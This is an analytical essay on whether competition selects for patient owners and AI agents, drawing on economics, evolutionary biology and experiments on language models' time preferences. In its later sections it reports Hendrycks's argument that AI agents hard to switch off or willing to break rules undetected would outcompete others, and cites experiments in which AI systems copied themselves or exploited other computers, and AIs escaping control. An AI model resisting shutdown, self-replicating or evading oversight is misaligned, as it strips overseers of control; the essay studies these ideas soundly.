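A rival that grows fast for a short time may defeat a patient owner before patience has produced an advantage. Suppose a patient firm and a reckless one start out equal in size. The patient firm grows by 5 percent a year, while the reckless one grows by 20 percent by stripping its mines, forests and fisheries. Once the reckless firm is ten times as large as the patient one, which takes about 17 years, it can seize everything. A patient firm that grew 2 percentage points faster than its rival would need about 115 years to become ten times as large. The reckless firm's mines would be empty by the twentieth year, but that would be too late to help the patient firm, whose own mines would already have been seized.

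Christiano conceded in the comments on his essay that an impatient competitor could win irreversibly in this way. A patient firm that saw the danger would have a strong reason to race too, since it cares more about the long future it would lose. But then both firms strip their land, and the patient one can't start conserving until the race ends.

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi considers how one country might win such a victory over the others. The Industrial Revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1 percent to about 15 percent. A similar acceleration today might raise one country's share from 15 percent to 95 percent. But the acceleration might also happen in many countries at once and leave the balance of power unchanged.

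The economic lead a country needs to conquer others depends on weapons. Assadi notes that North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and artillery give it far more than a twentieth of the influence. But if a nuclear power were the only country able to block missiles, it might conquer the world without any economic lead.

### Why patient endowments don't already own the world

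When Benjamin Franklin died in 1790, he left 1,000 pounds each to Boston and Philadelphia. The cities were to lend the money to young tradesmen at 5 percent interest, spend most of the fund after a hundred years and let the rest grow for another hundred. Franklin calculated that each fund would grow to about 4 million pounds, or roughly 18 million dollars at the exchange rate of his day. In 1990 Boston had about 5 million dollars and Philadelphia a little over 2 million. Some borrowers had failed to repay, and demand for the loans had faded as apprenticeship declined.

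Even if everything had gone to plan, Franklin's funds would not have taken over the American economy. On the usual historical estimates, American output measured in dollars also grew by about 5 percent a year over the two centuries, so a fund that reinvested everything at 5 percent would have ended with no larger a share of the economy than it started with. A patient investor gains a larger share only if their wealth grows faster than everyone else's, and lending to tradesmen at a fixed rate was too cautious for that.

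University endowments have earned better returns, but universities spend much of them. Harvard was founded in 1636, and its endowment of more than 50 billion dollars is about 0.03 percent of American household wealth. Universities typically spend 4 to 5 percent of their endowments each year. If investments return 7 percent, endowments grow by only 2 or 3 percent, slower than the economy usually grows before adjusting for inflation. Without new gifts, their share of the country's wealth would shrink.

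The law also limits how long a fortune can accumulate after its owner dies. Peter Thellusson, a London merchant who died in 1797, left about 600,000 pounds to accumulate for as long as certain living descendants survived. Parliament was alarmed that one family might grow so rich, and in 1800 it restricted such accumulation, in most cases to 21 years. Thellusson's will stood, but lawsuits and poor management consumed so much that the estate was little larger when his heirs divided it in 1859. English courts had already developed the rule against perpetuities, which voids a gift that might take effect more than 21 years after the death of everyone alive when the donor made it. Charities can last longer, but American law requires private foundations to pay out about 5 percent of their investments each year, so even a patient foundation grows no faster than an impatient investor who chooses to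 spend at that rate.

These limits can loosen or tighten. South Dakota and several other American states have abolished the rule against perpetuities, so family trusts there can last forever. But in 2025 Congress raised the tax on the investment income of the richest private universities from 1.4 percent to as much as 8 percent.

Monasteries came closest to the families in Ramsey's model. They didn't die, they had no heirs to divide their land, and they could refuse to sell it. By one common estimate, English monasteries came to hold about a quarter of the country's landed wealth. Kings had tried to slow this accumulation since 1279 by restricting gifts of land to the Church. Between 1536 and 1540, Henry VIII closed the monasteries, took their property, and soon sold much of it. France's revolutionary government did much the same to the Church in 1789.

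One seizure in nine centuries is a yearly risk of about 0.1 percent, which would hardly affect how much a patient owner saved. Yet that one seizure undid centuries of accumulation. The monasteries' wealth was part of what attracted the king, so the risk grew as they saved more. Patient AI firms would face a similar risk as long as a government could take their property. They would be safer if they controlled the government, but they would then owe their position to political power as well as patience.

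### What would stop the selection

Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His main example is the spread of agriculture. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported more people, so they tended to win when the two groups fought over territory. Nearly everyone ended up farming, though nobody had decided that everyone should.

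He argues that preventing such a future would take a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a strong advantage for defence. None of them guarantees success. A world government could ban a profitable but destructive practice, or tax the fastest-growing owners, because no rival state could gain by allowing what it forbade. But there has never been a world government, and Assadi points out that even one that lasted a million years would have ruled for only a tiny part of the time the Earth can still support life.

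Coordination without a government is possible, at least on a small scale. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered spots. Each fisher drew a starting spot by lot and moved along one spot a day, so everybody had a turn at the best ones. The fishers enforced these rules themselves. Larger powers find this harder because they hide their strengths and can't bind themselves to keep a promise. Assadi discusses possible remedies, such as having each party deposit money that it forfeits if it cheats, or jointly building robots to enforce a treaty.

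He doubts that AI agents could easily come to trust one another just by sharing their code. The code of a system built like today's neural networks may be no more transparent to other AIs than human brains are to us. Even readable code can be misleading. In a 2015 contest, programmers had to write software for nuclear inspections that looked sound but could give false results. The winning program would have let a country pass off an object with very little fissile material as a real warhead. Carlsmith's locusts also would not want to join an agreement to slow down, so the others would need the power to restrain them.

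If defence were much easier than attack, a group could ignore its competitors. Before ships could reach the Andaman Islands, the hunter-gatherers there could keep their way of life without competition from farmers. Assadi adds that people may have to consume less now to secure such a position for the distant future, so securing it may itself require patience.

The probability of an evolutionary future is at least the probability that all three conditions fail. Suppose someone thinks there is a 70 percent chance of no world government, a 60 percent chance of no strong coordination if there is no world government, and a 50 percent chance of no strong defensive advantage if the other two are missing. The lower bound is then 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 21 percent, as long as neither extinction nor an AI takeover comes first. Assadi doesn't defend any particular figures, but he argues that nobody can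 dismiss an evolutionary future without being very confident that at least one of the conditions will hold.

Coordination strong enough to restrain locusts could also stop the selection that favours patience. If it came soon, patient owners would have had little time to pull ahead, and the weight given to the distant future would depend on who drew up the agreement. If it came after several centuries of competition, the parties would be those that had reinvested the most and kept their property, and they might want something quite different from what people want today.

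## Does biological evolution favour patience?

In the economic models, the most patient owner grows richer than the others because savings earn interest. In biological evolution, a heritable trait spreads if those who have it leave more descendants in the long run than those who don't, and wealth helps only if it leads to more surviving offspring. An AI agent that can copy itself also has descendants of a kind, so biologists' and economists' work on how patience evolves may apply to it.

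Waiting can be beneficial in evolution too. A bird that builds a nest gives up time it could spend feeding, but raises more chicks later. Evolution favours the discount rate at which waiting leaves just as many descendants as not waiting.

### Saving for children who carry half your genes

*Malthusian Selection of Preferences* (Hansson and Stuart, 1990) examines how much each generation should save for the next. Collins (2013), in *Natural selection and saving*, counts it among the first articles on what rate of time preference might evolve. Hansson and Stuart assumed that families with more to consume per head grow faster. Selection then favours families that save just enough to give their members the highest consumption they can sustain, which happens when the interest rate equals the rate of population growth. If the interest rate were higher than that, a family that saved a little more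 would make all its later members better off and would outgrow the others. If the interest rate were lower, the family would spend more on equipping its new members with capital than the capital returned. The human population hardly grew for most of history, so the model implies an interest rate close to zero.

The anthropologist Alan Rogers (1994), in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, objected that Hansson and Stuart treated children as genetic copies of their parents. A child carries only half of each parent's genes. Suppose a mother has a rare gene that makes her save for her daughter. The daughter has a one in two chance of carrying the gene, so the gene spreads only if the daughter gains more than twice what the mother gives up. If the daughter receives the money at the age at which her mother saved it, the savings have one generation in which to double. The interest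 rate at which saving breaks even is therefore

interest rate = (ln 2)/T + population growth rate,

where T is the length of a generation in years. Rogers took T from Taiwanese records of 1906, which give 28.9 years, and assumed that prehistoric populations grew hardly at all. The result is 2.4 percent a year, close to the long-run interest rates that economists observe.

Rogers also used birth and death records from several populations to work out how patience should vary with age. A 20-year-old woman should discount a benefit five years away by about 5.9 percent a year, because she is about to enter her most fertile years and will be less fertile later. A benefit she will receive at 40 should be worth about 53 percent as much to her as the same benefit now. For delays of more than fifty years, people of all ages should discount at roughly 2 percent a year, because the benefit will mostly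 go to their descendants.

The match with real interest rates did not hold up. Robson and Szentes (2008), in a comment also titled *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, conclude that the prediction of 2 percent does not follow. They point out that mothers have daughters at different ages. A mother of 20 who saves for her newborn's twentieth year needs an interest rate of about 3.5 percent, so that the money doubles in twenty years. A mother of 30 who saves for her newborn's thirtieth year needs only 2.3 percent. A single market rate can't be the break-even rate for both, so most mothers will either save nothing for this purpose or want to save as much as they can. Robson and Szentes also found that Rogers valued all children equally, although a child whose mother has saved for her is more likely to survive and reproduce than one who gets nothing.

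It is unclear whether sexual reproduction makes a species impatient, and it may well increase patience in the model in *The Evolutionary Basis of Time Preference* (Robson, Szentes and Iantchev, 2012). Parents in this model divide their resources between their own survival and that of their newborns. Because each child is only half related to them, parents keep more for themselves than they would if they reproduced by cloning. Adults therefore live longer, and an adult who expects to live longer has more reason to wait.

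### Agents that copy themselves whole

Robin Hanson applied this literature to the distant future in two online posts on 15 April 1997. The first, *Evolved Preferences* (Hanson 1997), noted that sexual reproduction should favour discounting by a factor of two per generation. He credits this to Hansson and Stuart, though it matches Rogers's result. He argued that our descendants will need sex less as they find other ways to exchange information, and that the longer time horizon of asexual reproduction should win. He predicted a future of "very patient risk-averse asexual Bayesians", meaning cautious agents that reproduce alone and update their beliefs by the rules of probability.

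A reader asked whether this meant clones, immortals or parents who design their offspring. Hanson replied in *Re: Evolved Preferences* (1997) that he thought the analysis was the same for all of them. It depends on how likely the later beneficiary is to share the trait that led to the sacrifice. He gave the example of memes, ideas that spread from one mind to another. If the next host has only a 10 percent chance of holding the same idea, a sacrifice for that host has to bring a tenfold return, so selection among memes should favour even more impatience than selection among genes. Similar reasoning would apply to an AI agent's goals if they seldom survived retraining.

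Rogers's formula supports Hanson up to a point. If offspring are exact copies of their parents, the term (ln 2)/T disappears and only the population growth rate remains, as in Hansson and Stuart's model. For a given growth rate, evolution then favours more patience when parents pass on all their genes than when they pass on half. Robson and colleagues' model weakens this conclusion, because in it giving up sexual reproduction could reduce patience.

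The growth term is the larger difficulty, because agents that can grow rapidly lose more by waiting. The same reader thought Hanson's prediction resembled the patient, immortal beings of science fiction. Hanson answered that those beings don't grow "as fast as possible", as the models predict, and compared his agents to grey goo, an imaginary swarm of tiny machines that turn everything into copies of themselves.

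### How growth makes agents impatient

In a growing population, an early child is worth more than a late one because it can start having children of its own sooner. *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty* (Robson and Samuelson, 2008) shows that if individuals' risks are independent of one another, selection favours discounting at the population growth rate plus the death rate. Suppose a population grows by 3 percent a year and a woman has a 2 percent chance of dying within the year. If she puts off having a child until next year, she falls 3 percent behind the rest of the population and may not live to have it. To make up for both, she would need to have 1.03/0.98, or about 1.05, children next year for each one she gives up now, which is a discount rate of about 5 percent.

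AI agents could multiply much faster. Suppose an agent copies itself whole, none of its copies are ever deleted, and their number doubles every year. An extra copy made now will have become two by next year, so a copy made next year is worth half as much. Copying whole avoids the halving that Rogers found in each human generation, but this growth causes a halving every year. Selection therefore favours a discount rate of 100 percent a year with the annual compounding used earlier, or ln 2 (about 69 percent) with continuous compounding.

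| Copies double every | Favoured discount rate (continuous) | Copies today that are worth 1,000 copies in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| month | 832% | practically none |
| year | 69% | 0.98 |
| 10 years | 6.9% | 500 |
| 100 years | 0.7% | 933 |
| never | 0% | 1,000 |

If copies double every year, an agent shaped entirely by selection would destroy a forest to make one extra copy today, even if the forest could support a thousand copies ten years from now. This holds even for an agent that is immortal and passes on its goals perfectly.

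Protecting agents from deletion doesn't by itself make competition favour more patient ones. Robson and Samuelson note that a change in the death rate doesn't change the favoured discount rate, because the growth rate changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. If better backups keep more copies alive, the population grows faster, and an early copy gains a bigger lead. Backups make agents more patient only when something else, such as a shortage of chips or electricity, limits new copies enough to hold the population steady. If 1 percent of copies then disappear each year and are replaced, the favoured rate is about 1 percent. The rate is near zero only if growth and deaths are both near zero.

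The death rate matters less if any surviving copy can enjoy the benefit. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) compare how individuals, families and genes should discount the future when the only reason to do so is the risk of death. Suppose the population is constant, and each year every person has a 2 percent chance of dying individually and there is a 0.1 percent chance that everyone dies together. A selfish individual discounts at about 2.1 percent a year. A family that cares equally about all its members discounts at only 0.1 percent, because births replace individual deaths and only extinction can end the line. A gene discounts at about 1.1 percent if half of it is lost with each birth, because a new child only partly replaces a dead parent. Agents that copy themselves whole would be like the family, so a stable population of them with little risk of disappearing all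 at once could be as patient as Hanson predicted.

The formula fits humans only roughly. Among hunter-gatherers, the yearly death rate ranges from about 1 percent for ten-year-olds to 4 percent for sixty-year-olds, and the human population barely grew on average over two million years. Selection should therefore have produced discount rates of 1 to 4 percent, but Robson and Samuelson cite estimates as high as 12 to 20 percent for people today.

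They suggest that shared disasters may explain the difference. Suppose a population grows for many years and then an epidemic kills the same proportion of every family. The epidemic cancels the growth, so long-run average growth is close to zero, but it doesn't change which families are ahead. Between epidemics, early children are still worth more than late ones. Shared risks therefore push the favoured rate above the sum of average growth and average mortality. Identical AI agents might face many such risks, because they would all have the same flaws.

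Comparisons between species give the formula some support. Robson and colleagues point out that birds are less likely to be killed by predators than ground-dwelling mammals of similar size. Birds put more into maintaining their bodies and raising their young, and they may live even longer than the direct effect of lower predation would explain.

### Agents that want descendants for their own sake

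Most animals want food, mates and safety, and have descendants as a result, without thinking about how many they will have. In *On Evolved Values*, an essay on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson predicts that with enough further evolution, our descendants will know that they simply value having more descendants. He thinks this would work better than having many separate desires, because an agent in an unfamiliar environment could figure out directly what would help it reproduce. He expects this of both biological and artificial descendants.

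Such an agent would be exactly as patient as the conditions of reproduction favoured, and it would look after nature only if doing so led to more descendants. Hanson gives the example of someone who builds a bridge for everybody. This helps civilization today, but if the work leaves the builder with fewer descendants than their rivals, there will be fewer people like them to build bridges in future.

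Hanson argues that government wouldn't change the outcome much. If a democratic world government decided who could reproduce, selection would favour those who were good at gaining influence over it, and if an autocrat decided, it would favour those who were good at pleasing the autocrat. The only alternative he sees is to stop evolution or slow it drastically, which would take a strong government over the whole civilization. He doesn't think this is worth doing, because he fears that such a civilization would slowly decay.

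One commenter replied that human cultures have varied far more than human genes, and over periods too short for genetic evolution to explain. Hanson had already argued in the essay that selection acts on genes and culture together. A habit can spread for a while even as it reduces the numbers of those who spread it, but it should decline once there are fewer of them. This seems right in the very long run, but it leaves open how long agents with other values could flourish before then.

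### Eight centuries of falling interest rates

If selection made people more patient, interest rates should have fallen over the centuries, and they did. The world's real interest rate (the rate after inflation) was around 12 percent in the fourteenth century and is just over 1 percent today. The return on English land fell from about 10 percent in the thirteenth century to 1 or 2 percent. *Selection, Patience, and the Interest Rate* (Stefanski and Trew, 2020) argues that patient families had more children and came to make up more of the population.

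Their explanation rests on three premises: people differ in patience, children tend to inherit their parents' patience, and patient people have more children. Experiments and surveys support the claim that people differ, and studies of families in Denmark and Bangladesh have found that patience runs in families. The argument is the same whether children get their patience from their genes or their upbringing.

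Stefanski and Trew knew of no earlier test of the link between patience and number of children, so they ran one using a German household survey. In 2008, people rated their own patience from 0 to 10. The sample covers 17,452 heads of household and their partners, and the child count includes children who lived with them in 2008 and any who arrived by 2013. Among people aged 18 to 40 with similar incomes and family circumstances, each extra point of patience was associated with 0.022 more children, a difference of only about a fifth of a child between the least and the most patient. The link is statistically solid, but it could also run the other way, because bringing up children may teach patience and many of these people already had children when they rated theirs.

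To find out whether such differences could explain the fall in interest rates, Stefanski and Trew built a model with 2,000 types of family, a fixed amount of land and generations of 25 years. In the model, each family passes on its patience unchanged, and children are partly a form of saving, so patient families have more of them. A family that values next year at 97 percent of this year grows about 30 percent faster per generation than one that values it at 96 percent. Over the 28 generations from 1300 to 2000, this would multiply the first family's size relative to the second's by about 1,400.

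Nobody measured patience in 1300, so Stefanski and Trew worked backwards from the spread of patience in recent experiments and surveys. They set the amount of land in their model so that the population would grow from 0.37 billion in 1300 to 6.08 billion in 2000, and calculated what mix of families in 1300 would have led to today's spread of patience. In their reconstruction, about 90 percent of people in 1300 belonged to families with discount rates above roughly 10 percent a year. By 1600, more patient families had largely replaced them.

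Stefanski and Trew did not fit the model to past interest rates, yet its interest rate falls steadily and at a slowing pace, much as the real one did. They say the model explains most of the decline. But their approximate formula gives a rate of about 11 percent in 1300 and 6.3 percent in 2000, because they matched the end point to the return on shares. The historical series tracks safe government debt, which now pays about 1 percent. The model accounts for a little under half of the fall in that series.

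The model also passes a test on English wills from 1585 to 1638, which show that richer men left more surviving children. Its predictions are close to the records for fortunes of up to five times the median, but about one child too high for larger fortunes.

Stefanski and Trew reject several rival explanations:

- **Economic growth.** Faster growth should raise interest rates, because people who expect to be richer have less reason to save. Growth was close to zero until about 1800 and then sped up, so it should have pushed rates up.
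- **Longer lives.** People who expect to live longer may save more, but life expectancy was flat until the nineteenth century, long after interest rates had begun to fall. In England it even fell between 1550 and 1750.
- **Safer loans.** Lenders charge less when they are more confident of getting their money back. But the series uses debt from whichever country was the safest borrower of its day, and none of that debt was ever in default. English land was also a very safe investment even in the Middle Ages.
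- **Less fear of risk.** The effect would depend on how people's attitudes changed, but the evidence suggests that they became more cautious, if anything, which would make the fall harder to explain.
- **A less predictable economy.** Greater uncertainty makes people save more, which lowers interest rates. But violence declined and insurance improved, so people's consumption probably became steadier.

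Even with these rival explanations ruled out, people might have become more patient through schooling or religion, rather than because patient families had more children. The model suggests that selection could have produced a large part of the fall, if patience passes from parent to child and raises the number of children as strongly as Stefanski and Trew assume.

Human populations also grew slowly enough to allow patience. They rose from 0.37 to 6.08 billion in 700 years, or only 0.4 percent a year, so the growth term in Robson and Samuelson's formula was tiny. The term would be much larger for AI agents whose numbers doubled every year.

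Even in these favourable conditions, the most patient families in Stefanski and Trew's model need thousands of years to take over. *Evolution of Impatience* (2015) describes the opposite worry about theories of this kind, that evolution favours the patient so strongly that it favours them over the smart.

How much people gain from patience also depends on where they live. A farmer who plants a crop gives up food or labour now for a harvest months later. According to Stefanski and Trew's summary, the economists Oded Galor and Ömer Özak argued in *The Agricultural Origins of Time Preference* (2016) that where the harvest rewarded this sacrifice well, patient people prospered and had more children, so a growing share of the population took a long view. Patience would have spread more slowly on poor soil, where farmers gained little by waiting. Galor and Özak found that historical differences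 in crop yields help to explain how much weight people in different places give to the long term today.

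## Would AI agents and AI firms be selected for patience?

In Galor and Özak's account, patience spread where farmers kept their harvests and passed their outlook on to their children. Today's AI agents keep nothing they earn, and developers decide what their successors will be like. Competition could still make them more patient if they meet the three conditions that the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out for natural selection. Individuals must vary, later generations must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. In an economy of savers, the last condition means patient agents accumulate resources faster than impatient ones.

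### The three conditions applied to patience

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety thinks AI will easily meet Lewontin's conditions. He expects companies to give their agents many different goals and constraints, so the agents will vary. New versions resemble old ones because developers reuse code, training data and designs, and copy whatever works for their rivals. Useful agents spread faster than useless ones.

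The conditions must also hold for patience in particular. Hendrycks relies on the Price equation, which describes how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next. If copies are exact, it reads

change in average = Cov(w, z)/w̄,

where z is the trait, w is the number of copies each agent leaves and w̄ is the average of w. The average therefore moves only if the trait goes together with being copied. Suppose half of all agents have a discount rate of 1 percent and half a rate of 10 percent, for an average of 5.5 percent. If buyers choose agents for their coding skill and patience makes no difference to that, the average stays at 5.5 percent. If buyers like quick results and copy the impatient agents twice as often, it rises to 7 percent. And if developers retrain every new version to the same rate, the agents no longer differ and selection has nothing to work on.

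Today developers and customers choose which models to copy, and they pay for usefulness. The law treats an AI system as property, so any money a trading agent makes belongs to whoever runs it. Web browsers, one of Hendrycks's examples, are selected in the same way. Chrome displaced Internet Explorer because users preferred it, and saving played no part.

### What would have to change

For selection to act on the agents' own saving, an agent would have to keep its earnings and decide how much of them to reinvest. It would also need something other than reinvestment to spend them on. Patient people become richer than impatient people because impatient people consume their capital, but an agent that wants nothing for itself reinvests everything by default. Finally, the agent would have to use its savings to run more copies of itself or to build successors that are equally patient.

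Christiano's *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation* begins with a model in which whoever controls resources now also controls what those resources produce. He calls the model naive and empirically untenable. If it were true, the people who own AI systems today would always own what the systems produce, and the systems' patience would never affect who owned what. An AI agent's patience could start to matter if, for example, a founder left a company to a trust that the agent ran and from which nobody could withdraw money. If two agents ran such trusts, the trust whose agent spent less of its capital each year would grow faster, as with the two investors described earlier.

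The economist Anton Korinek has studied economies in which machines are economic actors in their own right. In *Artificially Intelligent Agents*, Korinek (2018) points out that programs already make a growing number of corporate decisions, such as screening job applicants, and asks what would determine how resources are split between such agents and humans. According to Darden Ideas to Action's *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, he thinks superintelligent machines or enhanced humans might take a growing share of scarce resources and push ordinary people below subsistence. NBER's *The Economics of Transformative AI* explains that the number of intelligent machines might keep growing because people could produce them as they now produce factories, and accumulate both without limit.

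None of this requires patience. An AI firm that earns more from a megawatt of electricity than a household is willing to pay for it can outbid the household this year, even if it cares nothing about next year.

### Breeding or natural selection

Hendrycks worries mainly about selfishness, by which he means behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. He argues that agents with weak constraints will outperform agents with strong ones because they have more options. For example, an agent that must never break the law will lose business to one that only has to avoid getting caught. He also expects agents that are hard to switch off to outlast the rest. Being hard to switch off would lower their hazard rate and give them more reason to wait for later benefits.

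In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI may meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They compare AI development to the breeding of domestic animals. Many breeds of dog are meek because people stopped aggressive dogs from reproducing. Similarly, people decide which AI models to build and release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself. Boudry and Friederich add that competition made flying safer, because passengers avoided airlines with bad safety records.

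They don't claim that breeding makes AI safe, since people also breed fighting dogs and an army may want a lethal machine. The result depends on what the breeders want. A pension fund might want an agent that plans forty years ahead, while a day trader might want one that plans only minutes ahead. A developer would rather sell both the same model and let each customer set the horizon. That market selects for agents that adopt their user's patience.

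The argument continued in 2026, when Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguished "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without that control. They object that when anyone can download and modify a model, many users shape which versions spread, and the process looks more like an ecosystem than breeding. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that medieval farmers also bred their crops without a central plan. He argues that having many breeders with different tastes makes it less likely that all AIs will turn out alike.

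In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or exploited weaknesses in other computers to do so. They concede that this behaviour is not yet a consequence of evolution, but they think it could lead to uncontrolled evolution. Boudry finds it plausible that some AIs will eventually reproduce in the wild. He expects a long contest, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins permanently.

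Boudry and Friederich have the stronger argument about the present situation, because people still choose which models to train and sell. But an escape would not produce the selection that the hopeful argument needs either. A program that spreads by breaking into computers has no secure savings, and while its numbers are growing, selection favours discounting at the growth rate, so it would gain more from copying itself immediately than from waiting.

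Boudry and Friederich also mention that advanced AIs outside human control might plan their own development instead of leaving it to blind selection. This possibility suits the hopeful argument better, because an AI that designed its own successors could pass its patience on to all of them, and Christiano's argument depends on values lasting in this way. The AI would still need property before its patience could make it richer.

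### Long tasks and distant outcomes

AI agents have become much better at long tasks, which might look like growing patience. The research organisation METR measures this ability with a "time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. METR (2026) put the time horizon of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at about 3.5 minutes. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, at least 270 times as long.

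The figure is a lower bound because METR is running out of tasks that are hard enough. In January 2026 it raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. In its February 2026 progress report, METR described even the larger set as nearly saturated. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

The tests give a model a task and record whether it completes it. They never offer the model a choice between a small benefit now and a larger one later, so they don't measure patience. A contractor who can run a two-year logging operation has more skill than someone who can fell a single tree, but may care no more about the forest. Similarly, an impatient AI firm could use its ability to complete long tasks to plan a mine. Sixteen hours of work is also very short compared with the centuries over which a forest yields benefits.

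### What the discount factor sets

The discount factor γ used in reinforcement learning may seem to measure an AI's patience more directly. When γ is below 1, training favours behaviour that earns reward in fewer steps. Developers often set γ to 1 when training language models on tasks with a clear end, which makes a late reward count as much as an early one.

But γ applies only to rewards that the training includes. Suppose a developer trains an agent to manage a simulated forest for ten years, rewards it for timber sales and sets γ = 1. A sale in the tenth year counts as much as one in the first, so the agent is perfectly patient by the usual measure. Yet trees still standing when the simulation ends add no reward, so the best policy is to clear the whole forest before then. The developer could add a reward for trees standing at the end, but the size of that reward would then determine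 how much forest survived, even with γ unchanged.

γ also does not determine how a trained model will treat time when people use it. Language models learn most of what they know by predicting human text, which involves no discounted rewards. Their later training mostly rewards things like correct code or helpful answers, and seldom involves choices between this decade and the next. Researchers have to ask such a model to choose between early and late benefits to find out how it weighs them.

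### How patient are language models?

The experiments disagree about whether models are more or less patient than people. *LLM economicus?* (2024) tested sums of up to 1,000 dollars and delays from one month to fifty years, and found that every model discounted more steeply than humans. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) found the opposite with newer models and a different test, the Kirby questionnaire, which consists of 27 choices between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. Both express patience with the same hyperbolic formula,

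value today = amount/(1 + k × delay),

where a higher k means less patience. In the Kirby questionnaire the delay is in days. The last column of the table applies the formula to a delay of one year.

| Who answered | k | Value today of 100 due in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and Gemini | 0.0016 | 63 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | 63 |
| Qwen3-8B, playing a heroin user | 0.0025 | 52 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 52 |
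| Qwen3-4B, playing a heroin user | 0.0041 | 40 |
| People without addiction | 0.013 | 17 |
| People with heroin addiction | 0.025 | 10 |

The models look patient only when compared with people who answered the same questionnaire. An investor who considered 100 in a year to be worth 63 today would reject any one-year investment that returned less than 58 percent.

The answers also depend on the prompt. Asking the two Qwen models to play a heroin user raised k by about 1.6 times, roughly the same as the difference between the larger and the smaller model. Copying a model therefore doesn't necessarily copy its patience, because the next user may write a different prompt.

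*Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, examined how AI models discount future money. The models chose between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of one to sixty months. A hyperbolic discount curve closely fitted the choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and hyperbolic curves fitted larger models better than smaller ones. Mazeika and colleagues take this to mean that larger models give considerable weight to the future.

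The shape alone doesn't establish that, because a hyperbolic curve with a high k still discounts very steeply at first. But its yearly discount rate falls as the delay grows. If Claude's k of 0.0016 held for very long delays, which the questionnaire doesn't test, 100 due in a century would be worth 1.7 today. A constant rate of about 4 percent a year gives the same value.

Hyperbolic discounting makes an agent's promises less reliable. With the same k, an agent would rather fell a forest for 130 in eleven years, worth about 17.5 today, than for 100 in ten years, worth about 14.6. When the tenth year arrives, the 100 is available at once and the 130, still a year away, is worth only 82, so the agent fells the forest a year earlier than it planned.

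AI models may not have stable time preferences. *Utility Engineering* reports that models' preferences over many kinds of outcome are surprisingly coherent, and more so in larger models. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found much less coherence in choices about time. In its experiments, models chose between a smaller reward sooner and a later one of about 25, 55 or 85 dollars. A sensible chooser is more willing to wait when the extra money is larger or the delay is shorter, but most models, including several that reason at length before answering, did not follow this pattern.

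Models may also be estimating what somebody else would want. In *EconEvals* (2025), they chose on behalf of a user between 100 dollars now and another sum later. One version of the test gave the yearly interest rate the user wanted them to apply. A model that does this well can be as patient as each user asks. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) includes a transcript in which a model was asked how it had chosen between 20 cents in four weeks and a slightly smaller amount sooner. It replied that it had no use for money and had estimated how people usually choose. Models' explanations of their own answers are often unreliable, but this one is consistent with the finding that changing a model's persona changes its answer.

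### Patient agents that forecast badly

An agent that consistently prefers early rewards may not be impatient. Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, show that an agent with no time preference will act as though it discounts the future if its forecasts get less accurate the further ahead it looks.

In their model, an agent estimates the true value u of a future event. It receives a signal s, which equals u plus random noise, and the variance of the noise grows in proportion to the delay t. The agent also knows that events of this kind are worth μ on average, and how much they vary around that average. The noisier the signal, the more it should rely on the average. Its best estimate is

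μ + D(t)(s − μ), where D(t) = 1/(1 + αt),

and α is the noise variance added per unit of time divided by the variance of the events' true values. If μ is zero, the estimate comes out on average at D(t) × u. The agent therefore behaves like a hyperbolic discounter, although it cares about every year equally.

If α is 0.1 per year, the agent acts as if a benefit ten years away had half its true value and one a hundred years away had 9 percent. If better forecasting cut the noise variance to a tenth, those weights would rise to 91 and 50 percent. The agent would look far more patient without caring any more about the future.

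Gabaix and Laibson cite an experiment with monkeys that supports this. In an abstract task on a computer, the monkeys seemed to discount rewards by 10 percent per second. In a task that resembled foraging but had the same timing, they hardly discounted at all. An AI agent might likewise act patiently in software, where it has a lot of experience, and short-sightedly in forestry.

Competition rewards accurate forecasts because they make money, so AI agents could come to act more patiently even if nobody selected them for patience. This route to patient behaviour seems more likely than selection on the agents' own savings, because it works while humans still own everything.

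But better forecasting wouldn't protect every forest. Suppose forests are worth 50 to an agent on average, but one is worth 80 and another 20. With D = 0.5, the agent's estimates will average 65 and 35. If clearing either forest pays 70, an agent that goes by these estimates clears both, while a perfect forecaster keeps the more valuable one. If clearing pays only 30, the poor forecaster keeps both, while the perfect forecaster clears the less valuable one. Accurate forecasts save forests that are unusually valuable to the agent, but can lead it to clear others that it would have kept under uncertainty.

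### The owners' horizon

While people own AI firms, an agent can act on its patience only as far as the owners allow. Suppose an agent with a discount rate of 1 percent a year can spend 20 today on a project that will pay 100 in thirty years. The agent values that payment at 74 today. Owners who require a return of 10 percent a year value it at only 5.7, so they reject the project. If the agent keeps proposing such projects, they can replace it with one that applies their rate.

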